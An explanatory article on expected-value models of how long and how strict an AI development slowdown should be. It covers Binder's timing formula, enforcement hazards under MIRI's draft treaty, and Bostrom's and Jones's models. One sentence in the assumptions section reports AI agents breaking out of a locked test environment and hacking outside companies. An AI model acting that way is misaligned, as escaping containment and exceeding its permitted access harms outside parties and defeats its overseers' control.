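# How the dangers of enforcing an AI slowdown enter expected-value models, and how they change its best length and strictness

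## Why the length of a slowdown depends on the risk of waiting

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and governments develop the most capable AI systems. It can range from a limit on one kind of research to a worldwide halt. Its supporters mostly want time for safety research, especially on how to make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than the best human experts in practically every field) pursue the goals its developers intend. Any slowdown involves a choice between launching such a system early, with whatever risk of disaster it carries on that date, and waiting so that safety work can reduce the risk. Waiting also prolongs humanity's exposure to nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could have helped to remove.

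Somebody also has to enforce the slowdown, and enforcement can bring its own dangers, such as a war over suspected cheating, an oppressive control apparatus or a hurried restart after the rules collapse. Enforcement hazard is the chance of catastrophe that comes from imposing, policing or ending a slowdown, on top of the risks that exist anyway. Expected-value models, which multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, let analysts weigh that hazard against the benefits of delay. How much the hazard shortens the best slowdown or makes it less strict depends partly on where in the model they include it. The natural starting point is a model that leaves it out.

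On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the think tank IFP considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a more definite plan, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

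### Dangers that build up and dangers that come at once

The hazard rate is the chance per year (or per month) that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the general rule that the probability of surviving to a given date is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the sum of all the hazard up to that date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months. The total hazard is 0.12, so the chance of surviving the year is e^(−0.12), or about 89%, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the later months count only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier ones.

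A yearly risk that seems small enough to dismiss becomes large over a long enough period. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 3% over 30 years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways such danger can arise. State risk grows the longer we stay in a situation. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless somebody deflects them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, which some writers call transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation, and it does not generally grow with the time the move takes. The standard example is the launch of superintelligence.

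Because of this difference, delay is valuable only if people use the time to make the step safer. If launching is dangerous and nobody learns anything in the meantime, the danger will be the same in ten years as it is today, and humanity will have faced ten more years of state risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the position to that of a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but every month without it adds a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and a more skilful surgeon may or may not become available.

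### Binder's model

In 2021 Binder combined the two kinds of risk in one formula, which Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. The formula is short enough to derive in full.

Start with the wait. Let λ be the background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than launching advanced AI, with no slowdown in force. Over any short stretch of time the probability of having survived shrinks in proportion to λ, so after T years it is

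e^(−λT).

Next comes the launch. Let p0 be the launch risk today, meaning the probability that deploying superintelligent AI now ends in catastrophe. Safety work lowers it at a steady proportional rate r, so that after T years the launch risk is

p(T) = p0 e^(−rT).

A good outcome requires humanity to survive the wait and then to survive the launch. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

V(T) = e^(−λT) (1 − p0 e^(−rT)).

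If a good outcome counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, V(T) is also the expected value of waiting T years, and the best slowdown is the one that makes it largest. To find it, differentiate V with respect to T:

dV/dT = e^(−λT) [ r p(T) − λ (1 − p(T)) ].

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The term r p(T) is the benefit of waiting a little longer, which is the rate at which launch risk is falling. The term λ(1 − p(T)) is the loss from waiting. It is smaller than λ because, in this model, a background catastrophe such as an asteroid impact causes a loss only if the launch would have gone well.

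More waiting therefore helps as long as

r p(T) / (1 − p(T)) > λ.

The left-hand side is the relative gain in the chance of a safe launch: how fast that chance is growing, as a share of its present size. Gan calls this comparison the safety-versus-exposure condition. As p(T) falls the left-hand side keeps shrinking, since there is less and less risk left to remove, while λ stays where it is. The two meet at most once, which means there is a single best date. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the launch risk at that date:

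p* = λ / (r + λ).

Today's launch risk p0 has dropped out. A more dangerous starting point lengthens the wait but leaves the acceptable risk at the end of it unchanged. The length follows from asking when p0 e^(−rT) reaches p*:

T* = (1/r) ln[ p0 (r + λ) / λ ].

If p0 is already at or below p*, the best length is zero and the model favours an immediate launch.

If the background hazard is constant, the probability of surviving the wait approaches zero as the wait lengthens, so a permanent ban scores worse than any launch that has some chance of success. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same result for permanent technological stagnation. The result holds only if λ stays above some floor forever, and nobody knows whether it will. It would not apply to a world that had driven its other risks towards zero.

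### A reference calculation

Suppose p0 is 20%, r is 10% a year and λ is 0.1% a year. The two yearly rates come from Binder's illustration. All three numbers are assumptions, not forecasts.

The best launch risk is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. The best length is 10 × ln(20.2), or about 30 years. Humanity faces a background risk of about 3% over those 30 years and a launch risk of about 1% at the end, so the chance of a good outcome is about 96%, compared with 80% for launching today.

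| Years of waiting (T) | Launch risk at that date | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The first ten years of waiting bring almost three quarters of the possible gain. At the start, the chance of a safe launch grows at a relative rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the background hazard. That rate falls to 0.8% after ten years and to under 0.3% after twenty.

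By contrast, the curve is very flat near the optimum. Any launch between about year 25 and year 40 comes within half a percentage point of the best result, so the "30 years" deserves little weight as a precise recommendation. The results do support waiting decades rather than months. After 223 years, however, the background hazard alone has cut humanity's chances by a fifth, and from then on even a perfectly safe AI could no longer beat launching today at 20% risk.

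### How much rests on the inputs

The background hazard is the easiest input to check against published estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the coming century, which are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. These state risks add up to an average of only about 0.003% a year. McAleese concludes that if nothing else threatened humanity, a delay of a thousand years would do little harm.

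Ord gives larger estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30 over the century), unforeseen dangers of human making (another 1 in 30) and a further group of risks (1 in 50), which McAleese combines into roughly 8%. McAleese classes these as step risks, because they arrive when somebody develops a dangerous technology. But if biotechnology advances while AI stands still, its steps fall within the waiting period, and a model of when to launch AI can treat them much like another yearly risk. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is a little under 0.1% a year, close to the λ of the reference calculation. If governments would hold back the other technologies too, the yearly risk should be set nearer to 0.003%, and the best wait grows from 30 years to 65.

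The risk of waiting may not be constant. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, hazard depends on the level of technology and on how much a society spends on safety, because new technology can solve old dangers and richer societies are willing to pay more for protection. They criticise a literature that treats standing still as perfectly safe. Binder's model avoids that mistake, since waiting always carries a risk, λ, but it keeps λ constant throughout the wait.

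The evidence for the rate of safety progress is much weaker. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a year of research might reduce an initial launch risk of 50% by one percentage point, a proportional decline of 2% in the first year. Gan's scenario is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments about the period when AI does AI research. In it, the hazard would halve every 2.9 months if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, which corresponds to an r of about 287% a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although they do not measure quite the same thing, since Gan's hazard accrues throughout development and McAleese's risk comes with a single launch. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces.

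Changing one input of the reference calculation at a time gives the following.

| Input | Best launch risk | Best length | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| p0 = 50% | 1.0% | 39 years | 95.2% |
| r = 2% a year | 4.8% | 72 years | 88.6% |
| r = 287% a year | 0.03% | 2.2 years | 99.7% |
| λ = 0.003% a year | 0.03% | 65 years | 99.8% |
| λ = 1% a year | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |

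In this model, the best length of a slowdown depends less on how dangerous AI is today (p0) than on how fast safety research works (r). Raising p0 from 20% to 50% adds nine years to a 30-year wait. When research progresses very fast, the best wait is short because the work is soon done. The best wait lengthens as progress slows, up to a maximum of about 80 years when r is a little above 1% a year. Below that rate, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best length starts to fall again, and it is zero when r is under 0.4% a year.

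If the background hazard λ were above 2.5% a year, even the first year of waiting would lose more than it gained, and launching at once would be best in the reference case.

### What the model takes for granted

Binder's formula assumes a single decision-maker who cares about humanity's survival and whose decision is final. No such decision-maker exists in 2026. A company can pause briefly on its own. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked test environment in July and hacked outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A long pause is harder to carry out alone. The experts in Nolan's report held that no single company can credibly slow down by itself, because less cautious rivals would take its place.

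Binder concluded that a government may want to launch sooner than is best for humanity if it cares more about its own survival. The yearly chance that an enemy destroys it is higher than the yearly chance of human extinction. If the government puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% and r is 10%, it would accept a launch risk of 9% and want to launch after eight years, 22 years sooner than a decision-maker acting for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could then do harm if it lowered launch risk enough for that government to want to launch, but not enough for launching to be in humanity's interest.

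The decision-maker can also launch at will. The clock starts when superintelligence can already be built, so every year of T is a year of slowdown. If the technology is still some years off, safety work done in those years requires no slowdown, and only the time after someone would otherwise have launched counts as delay. In *AI 2040*, that delay is the ten years from 2030. The model also has no setting for strictness, the share of frontier development that a slowdown stops. In the model, no launch happens before T and safety research continues at full speed until then, although much of that research may need access to the systems whose development a strict halt would prevent.

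Assuming steady progress is a further simplification. McAleese lists reasons why the pace might vary: researchers may solve the easy problems first, more people may join the field, and work done close to the launch may be more useful because researchers then know what kind of system they are dealing with. The condition for waiting compares each year's gain with that year's risk. If progress came in a burst late in the wait, the early years would wrongly seem not worth the risk, and someone who applied the condition year by year could stop just before the burst.

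The model treats catastrophe as total loss and all good outcomes as equally good, so a successful launch in 2056 is worth exactly as much as one tomorrow. It leaves out people who die of ordinary disease in the meantime, which is a large omission for anyone who cares chiefly about those now alive. Bostrom's own 2026 model counts them. All-or-nothing scoring also cannot represent outcomes such as a lasting tyranny, in which humanity survives but loses most of what made survival worthwhile, unless the analyst counts them as catastrophes.

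Binder's model has its most serious gap when someone has to enforce the slowdown, because λ covers only dangers that exist anyway and leaves out any that the enforcement causes. λ has the same value whether the world waits because nobody wants to launch or because inspectors and the threat of force hold back those who do.

An analyst can add the missing danger in three ways. The first is a one-time shock, q, which is the chance of catastrophe when governments impose the slowdown, however long it then lasts. The second is an extra yearly hazard, ε, which is added to λ for every year the slowdown is in force. The third is a raised resumption risk, which multiplies the launch risk by a factor k once development restarts, for example because computing power accumulated during the pause allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

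## A one-time shock: the crisis of imposing a global ban

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026, and the IASEAI conference published a version of the plan in its proceedings that July. The draft specifies how a ban would start and what its members could do to a state that refused it, which makes it a good case for studying a one-time shock.

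### How the ban would begin

The United States and China would lead a coalition that outlaws any AI training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The coalition would also stop research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

Much of the upheaval comes at the start. Members have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), register it and move it to facilities open to inspectors. Chip factories have to stop making AI chips until monitors can track their output. Under the proposed schedule, authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters close to the 16-chip limit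 would take until the second year, well past the 120-day deadline.

The coalition must also deal with states that stay out. Scher and colleagues expect the two superpowers to bring in nearly every other state by offering access to AI chips and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that did not join.

Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, against members and non-members alike. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The member taking action must explain itself publicly and may not annex territory, but it does not need the coalition's approval, and the coalition's governing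 council reviews the action only afterwards. The precedents in the draft include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that signatories may need to use military force against a state determined to press ahead, and that they should make this clear in advance to avoid miscalculation.

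Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also accept that the treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. They do not list war as a downside, although Article XII describes Protective Actions as escalatory.

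### Where a conflict could start

The 120-day search for chips is one likely time for a crisis. Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, an unregistered cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in about 12 days. A government that suspected such a cluster existed would have little time to check before deciding whether to attack.

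The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, so the coalition would also have to agree on inspections in Taiwan, whose status its two leading members dispute.

A strike on a state outside the treaty may be even more dangerous. Members promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but a non-member has made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

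These dangers come mainly from imposing the ban. Once inspectors know where the chips are and the important states have joined, the worst of the uncertainty is over, whether the ban then lasts five years or fifty. An analyst can therefore treat the danger as a step risk and enter it as the single probability q. Scher and colleagues don't estimate q, so the values below are only illustrative.

### Why the best length stays the same

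The baseline model gives V(T), the chance of a good outcome after a slowdown of T years. With a one-time shock, humanity must first get through the imposition of the ban, which has probability 1 − q. For any slowdown at all, the value becomes

(1 − q) V(T).

Without a slowdown there is no shock, and the value is still V(0) = 1 − p0.

The factor 1 − q is the same for every length, so it scales the whole curve down without moving its peak. In the reference calculation the best length is still 30 years and the best launch risk is still about 1%. What can change is whether that peak remains above the value of launching today. A slowdown of the best length, T*, is worth imposing only if (1 − q) V(T*) is greater than 1 − p0, or

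q < 1 − (1 − p0) / V(T*).

If launching today carries a 20% risk and waiting 30 years gives a 96.1% chance of a good outcome, the ceiling on the shock is 1 − 0.80/0.961, or about 17%. If the shock is larger than that, launching today does better than a slowdown of any length.

| One-time shock (q) | Best length | Chance of a good outcome at that length | Lengths that do better than no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
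| 0% | 30 years | 96.1% | up to 223 years |
| 1% | 30 years | 95.1% | 5 months to 213 years |
| 5% | 30 years | 91.3% | 2.5 to 172 years |
| 10% | 30 years | 86.5% | 6.4 to 118 years |
| 15% | 30 years | 81.7% | 15 to 60 years |
| 17% | none | 80.0% (launch today) | none |

The lower end of each range is the break-even length, the shortest slowdown that does better than none once its enforcement hazard is counted. With a 5% shock, it is about two and a half years. A one-year ban would cut the launch risk from 20% to 18%, but after including the danger of imposing it, humanity's chance of a good outcome would be 77.7%, worse than the 80% from launching at once. A five-year ban is still better than launching today, but the shock reduces its gain from 7.4 percentage points to 3.1.

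The one-time shock therefore favours a long slowdown or none at all, because a short one has too little time to bring benefits that outweigh the shock. Stopping and restarting is also harmful, since each restart brings another shock. If governments let the ban lapse every ten years and had to impose it again, three rounds with a 5% shock each would lower the chance of a good outcome after 30 years from 91.3% to 82.4%. Once a ban is in place, the shock has already happened, so even a frightening first few months are no reason to end the ban early.

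A slowdown takes longer to break even when safety research is slow. If r is 2% a year instead of 10%, a slowdown with a 5% shock must last about 16 years to break even. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. If research is that slow and the shock that large, a five-year pause would be worse than none.

### How much danger is worth accepting

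In the baseline model, today's launch risk (p0) had only a modest effect on the best length, but it has a much larger effect on the ceiling for the shock. The ceiling is 7% if p0 is 10%, and 47% if p0 is 50%. It can never exceed p0, because even a perfect slowdown can't remove more than all of today's launch risk.

This explains much of the disagreement over the treaty. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built on the current path would plausibly lead to human extinction, and someone who puts p0 at 90% can rationally accept a very dangerous ban. But Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify the halt. In the reference calculation, a 10% chance is enough only if imposing the halt carries a risk of less than 7%.

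A race to superintelligence could also start a war, so the comparison depends on the risk of war without a ban. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the risks of four possible futures. They judged the risk of war to be low under an internationally coordinated halt, and high under a US national project to dominate AI or a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's systems. Both researchers favour a halt, and their low rating fits a halt that the major powers want better than one they impose on a determined opponent. Still, only the danger that the ban adds counts against it. If the race carried a 5% risk of catastrophic war before launch, the ban could carry a risk of up to about 21%, instead of 17%, and still be the better choice.

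### Wars and tyrannies that people survive

So far q has meant a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, but most wars would not do that. Scher and colleagues say that humanity could probably survive the wars, attacks and police states that advanced AI might bring, and they are most concerned about humanity permanently losing control to AI. A regional war over a data centre should therefore count less heavily than extinction.

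The remedy is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the share of the future's value that it destroys. Call that share w. If the survivors continue the slowdown and later launch as planned, the value is

(1 − q) V(T) + q (1 − w) V(T) = (1 − wq) V(T),

so the number to compare with the ceiling is wq, not q.

Suppose that imposing the ban brings a 20% chance of a war that destroys a tenth of the future's value, and a separate 4% chance of a lasting global tyranny that leaves most people alive but destroys three quarters of that value. Weighting each probability by the share of value lost gives a shock of 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.75, or 5%, which is below the 17% ceiling. Comparing the ceiling with the unweighted 24% chance of either disaster would wrongly rule out any slowdown. The tyranny contributes 3 percentage points to the shock and the war contributes 2, although the tyranny is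 only a fifth as likely.

The weights reflect moral judgments as much as forecasts. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a disaster certain to kill 10% of people and a 10% chance of human extinction both give any one person a 10% chance of dying. His model treats the two as equally bad, though he notes that many people feel they are not. If they are equal, a war that kills a tenth of humanity has a weight of at least 10%. For someone who cares mostly about future generations, the weight could be far smaller if civilisation recovers, and far larger if the war makes tyranny or later extinction more likely.

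The formula also assumes that the ban survives the war. If the war destroyed the coalition and restarted the race, humanity would suffer the shock and lose the benefit of waiting.

### Jones's single roll of the dice

Jones's 2024 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* is about using advanced AI rather than banning it, but it shows clearly what happens when a modeller replaces a yearly risk with a one-time risk.

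In the simpler of Jones's two models, society decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones treats the whole period as a single moment, so society takes all the risk at once and, if it survives, everyone enjoys the higher consumption from then on. Society should add years of AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today.

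How long society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction.

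In Jones's richer model the danger is a one-time risk from the outset, and society should adopt the AI if that risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

This has the same form as the ceiling for the enforcement shock, except that the risk comes from the AI instead of the ban. A larger potential gain justifies a larger risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the cutoff is 4.9% if AI only raises growth to 10% a year, and 29% if it also halves the death rate.

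Compressing time keeps the mathematics simple, but it removes any chance to learn partway through. A society that really ran the AI for 40 years would have an 82% chance of reaching year 20, when it could look at the evidence and switch the system off. The simpler model also omits the discount rate, which measures how much less people value benefits that come later. The discount rate matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a growth model in which extinction risk rises over time, because a more impatient planner worries less about the distant years when the risk has become very high.

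Modeling a ban's danger as a fixed shock can also hide how much of that danger a shorter ban would avoid. Suppose enforcement carries a 0.5% risk for every year the ban lasts, which comes to about 14% over 30 years. If an analyst enters 14% as a fixed q, a ten-year ban appears to carry the full 14% risk, when its true risk is just under 5%. Jones's single roll avoids this problem because its risk rises with every additional year of AI use.

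### When the shock depends on the plan

The best length stays at 30 years only if q is the same for every length. But q may depend on length even if all the danger comes on the first day, because other governments will react to how long the ban is meant to last. A state might tolerate a two-year pause but fight a ban that would keep it from ever catching up with the leading powers.

Let q(T) be the shock from announcing a slowdown of T years, and q′(T) the amount by which one more intended year raises it. At the best length,

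r p(T) / (1 − p(T)) = λ + q′(T) / (1 − q(T)).

This is the baseline condition with one new term on the right, so the gain from waiting has to be larger to meet it. If the shock is 2% plus 0.2 percentage points for every intended year, the best length falls from 30 years to about 19, where the shock is 5.8%. A fixed shock of 5.8% would have left the best length at 30 years.

A longer commitment could instead make other states more willing to comply. A government that objects to a short ban might stall until it expires, but it could not do that with the MIRI treaty, which has no expiry date. If longer commitments do increase compliance, q′(T) would be negative and the best length would be more than 30 years. There is no evidence to settle which reaction is more likely. Strictness may also matter, since a limit on only the largest training runs would give fewer states a reason to resist.

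The shock might not come all at once either. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China start with joint declarations and information-sharing, then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and only later bring the full treaty into force. Five steps with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of 4.9%, hardly less than a single shock of 5%, but governments could stop after a bad step, before taking on the rest of the risk. However, AI development would continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that chips would spread and secret facilities would become more likely, and that once AI systems can do much of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A later ban would therefore be more intrusive, and probably more dangerous to impose.

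The danger continues after the ban is in place. Article XII lasts as long as the treaty, and a state could begin a secret project in year 15 as easily as in year one. Each member can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, any of which could turn into a confrontation. A member leaving the treaty must give twelve months' notice and give up its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. The chance of such a crisis grows with every year the ban lasts, so a single q cannot represent it.

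## An added yearly hazard: Bostrom's model of waiting

The simplest way to model a crisis that could come in any year of a ban is to add a constant yearly hazard, ε, to the background hazard λ.

### What a constant yearly hazard does to the best length

With enforcement in place, the probability of surviving a wait of T years falls from e^(−λT) to e^(−(λ+ε)T). The value of a slowdown becomes

V(T) = e^(−(λ+ε)T) (1 − p0 e^(−rT)).

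The baseline derivation carries over with λ + ε in place of λ. More waiting helps as long as r p(T) / (1 − p(T)) is greater than λ + ε, which gives a best launch risk of

p* = (λ + ε) / (r + λ + ε)

and a best length of

T* = (1/r) ln[ p0 (r + λ + ε) / (λ + ε) ].

A one-time shock left the best length where it was. A yearly hazard shortens it, as the reference calculation shows.

| Added yearly hazard (ε) | Best length | Launch risk at that date | Chance of a good outcome | Longest slowdown that does better than none |
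|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% | 223 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 2.0% | 93.6% | 112 years |
| 0.5% | 12.6 years | 5.7% | 87.5% | 36 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 9.9% | 83.4% | 17 years |
| 2% | 1.4 years | 17.4% | 80.2% | 2.9 years |
| 2.4% or more | none | 20% | 80.0% | none |

The first 0.1 percentage point of yearly hazard from enforcement shortens the best length by seven years, because it doubles the danger of waiting. As long as the total hazard is small compared with r, each further doubling shortens it by about (ln 2)/r, or roughly another seven years. The best length therefore depends much more on whether enforcement adds nothing or 0.1% a year than on whether it adds 0.5% or 0.6%.

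The hazard removes the case for any slowdown once ε reaches

r p0 / (1 − p0) − λ,

which is 2.4% a year in the reference calculation. The limit rises to 9.9% if today's launch risk is 50%. If safety research is slow, with r at 2%, it drops to 0.4%, so even a fairly safe enforcement regime could do more harm than good.

When the hazard is yearly, a ban has no minimum length it must reach to break even. A one-year ban with a yearly hazard of 0.5% raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81.4%, whereas a one-year ban with a one-time shock of 5% was worse than no ban. A ban can still last too long, because each further year helps only if its benefit outweighs the risk it adds. At the same 0.5% hazard, a 12.6-year ban gives an 87.5% chance of a good outcome, a 30-year ban gives 82.7%, and a 40-year ban is worse than launching today.

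As with the shock, a crisis that destroys only a share w of the future's value should count for less, so wε replaces ε in the formula. For example, a 2% yearly chance of a crisis that destroys a quarter of the future's value counts as 0.5% a year.

An added hazard of 0.5% a year is large for war alone. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war averages 0.001% a year, or one five-hundredth as much. To add 0.5% through war, enforcement would have to create something like a 5% yearly chance of a war that destroys a tenth of the future's value. A lasting tyranny, or a ban that nobody can lift, could add the same hazard at a much lower probability, because either would destroy far more of that value.

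### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's February 2026 paper also assigns a danger to each year of waiting, mostly from ordinary death. It takes a person-affecting standpoint, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and reverse ageing might save most of those who would otherwise die later.

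The basic model in Bostrom's paper gives everyone a constant yearly chance of dying, m0, until the launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average remaining life of 40 years. After a successful launch the yearly chance falls to m1 = 1/1400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The expected number of remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, is

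E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, this standpoint favors launching at any risk below 97%, because the expected years of life from launching, (1 − p0) × 1400, are then greater than 40. This cutoff depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

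When waiting is possible, the best date is the one at which the derivative of E(t) is zero. That requires p0 (m0 + r) e^(−rt) = m0 − m1, so

t* = (1/r) ln[ p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula closely resembles the one for long-run survival, with ordinary mortality in place of λ. It subtracts the small term m1 because people would still die, at a very low rate, after a successful launch.

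Since 2.5% a year is 25 times the background hazard in the reference calculation, the best wait is much shorter. With p0 at 20% and r at 10%, it falls from 30 years to under four months, and the launch risk by then is still 19%.

As in the survival model, both very slow and very fast research shorten the wait. At an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that immediate launch is best if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years; at 50% it is 3.9 years, and at 90% it is 1.7. (One published entry is wrong: for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

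A constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are, because most deaths come late in life. The world's 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The model uses 2.5%, more than three times that rate. Using 1% instead, which allows for today's population aging during the wait, lengthens the best wait at 50% initial risk from about 9.5 years to 18.

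Bostrom adds three refinements, two of which lengthen the best wait and one of which shortens it. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait at 50% risk and 10% progress from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Assuming people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lifespans raises it to 8.4 years.

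### Why the pause should come late

In a second version of the model, Bostrom splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build AGI, an AI with general human-level abilities or better. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that date and full deployment. He argues that safety work will go much faster at the start of Phase 2, since researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so progress soon slows.

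His main schedule has four stages. Safety work lowers the launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months) of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% indefinitely after that. The first stage removes about 30% of the launch risk, and by the end of the second the risk has nearly halved.

Suppose the system exists now and carries a 20% risk. A pause of 1.3 years lowers the risk to about 10.5%. If progress then slows so that the risk falls by only 5% a year, another year of waiting would remove about half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the people waiting would die. Bostrom's best pause in this case is therefore 1.3 years. The same few lengths (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. They are only as reliable as that schedule, which Bostrom supports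 with reasoning about how research works rather than measurements.

If planners can also speed up Phase 1, they often should, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would arrive in five years with an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years before the default date.

A short, late pause would also leave less time for enforcement to go wrong. At an added hazard of 0.5% a year, 1.3 years of enforcement carries a risk of about 0.65%, much less than the 10 percentage points removed by halving a 20% launch risk. But that benefit depends on governments or companies stopping just when a finished system is most tempting to use.

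Developers may also learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. Bostrom models this with repeated safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and lets planners decide after each result whether to launch. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in one scenario from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the launch risk. Planners would lose these gains under a ban with a fixed expiry date, because they would not be free to act on the results.

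### When waiting becomes deadlier or safer

Bostrom also tests changes in the death rate once AGI is within reach. In the pessimistic test the rate doubles to 1/20 a year, and in the optimistic test better medicine lowers it to 1/1400 a year before any launch. The table gives Bostrom's best pauses, using the 3% discount rate, for the scenario in which the system exists from the start and safety progress slows to 5% a year after 1.3 years.

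| Launch risk when the pause begins | Mortality stays at 1/40 | Mortality rises to 1/20 | Mortality falls to 1/1400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
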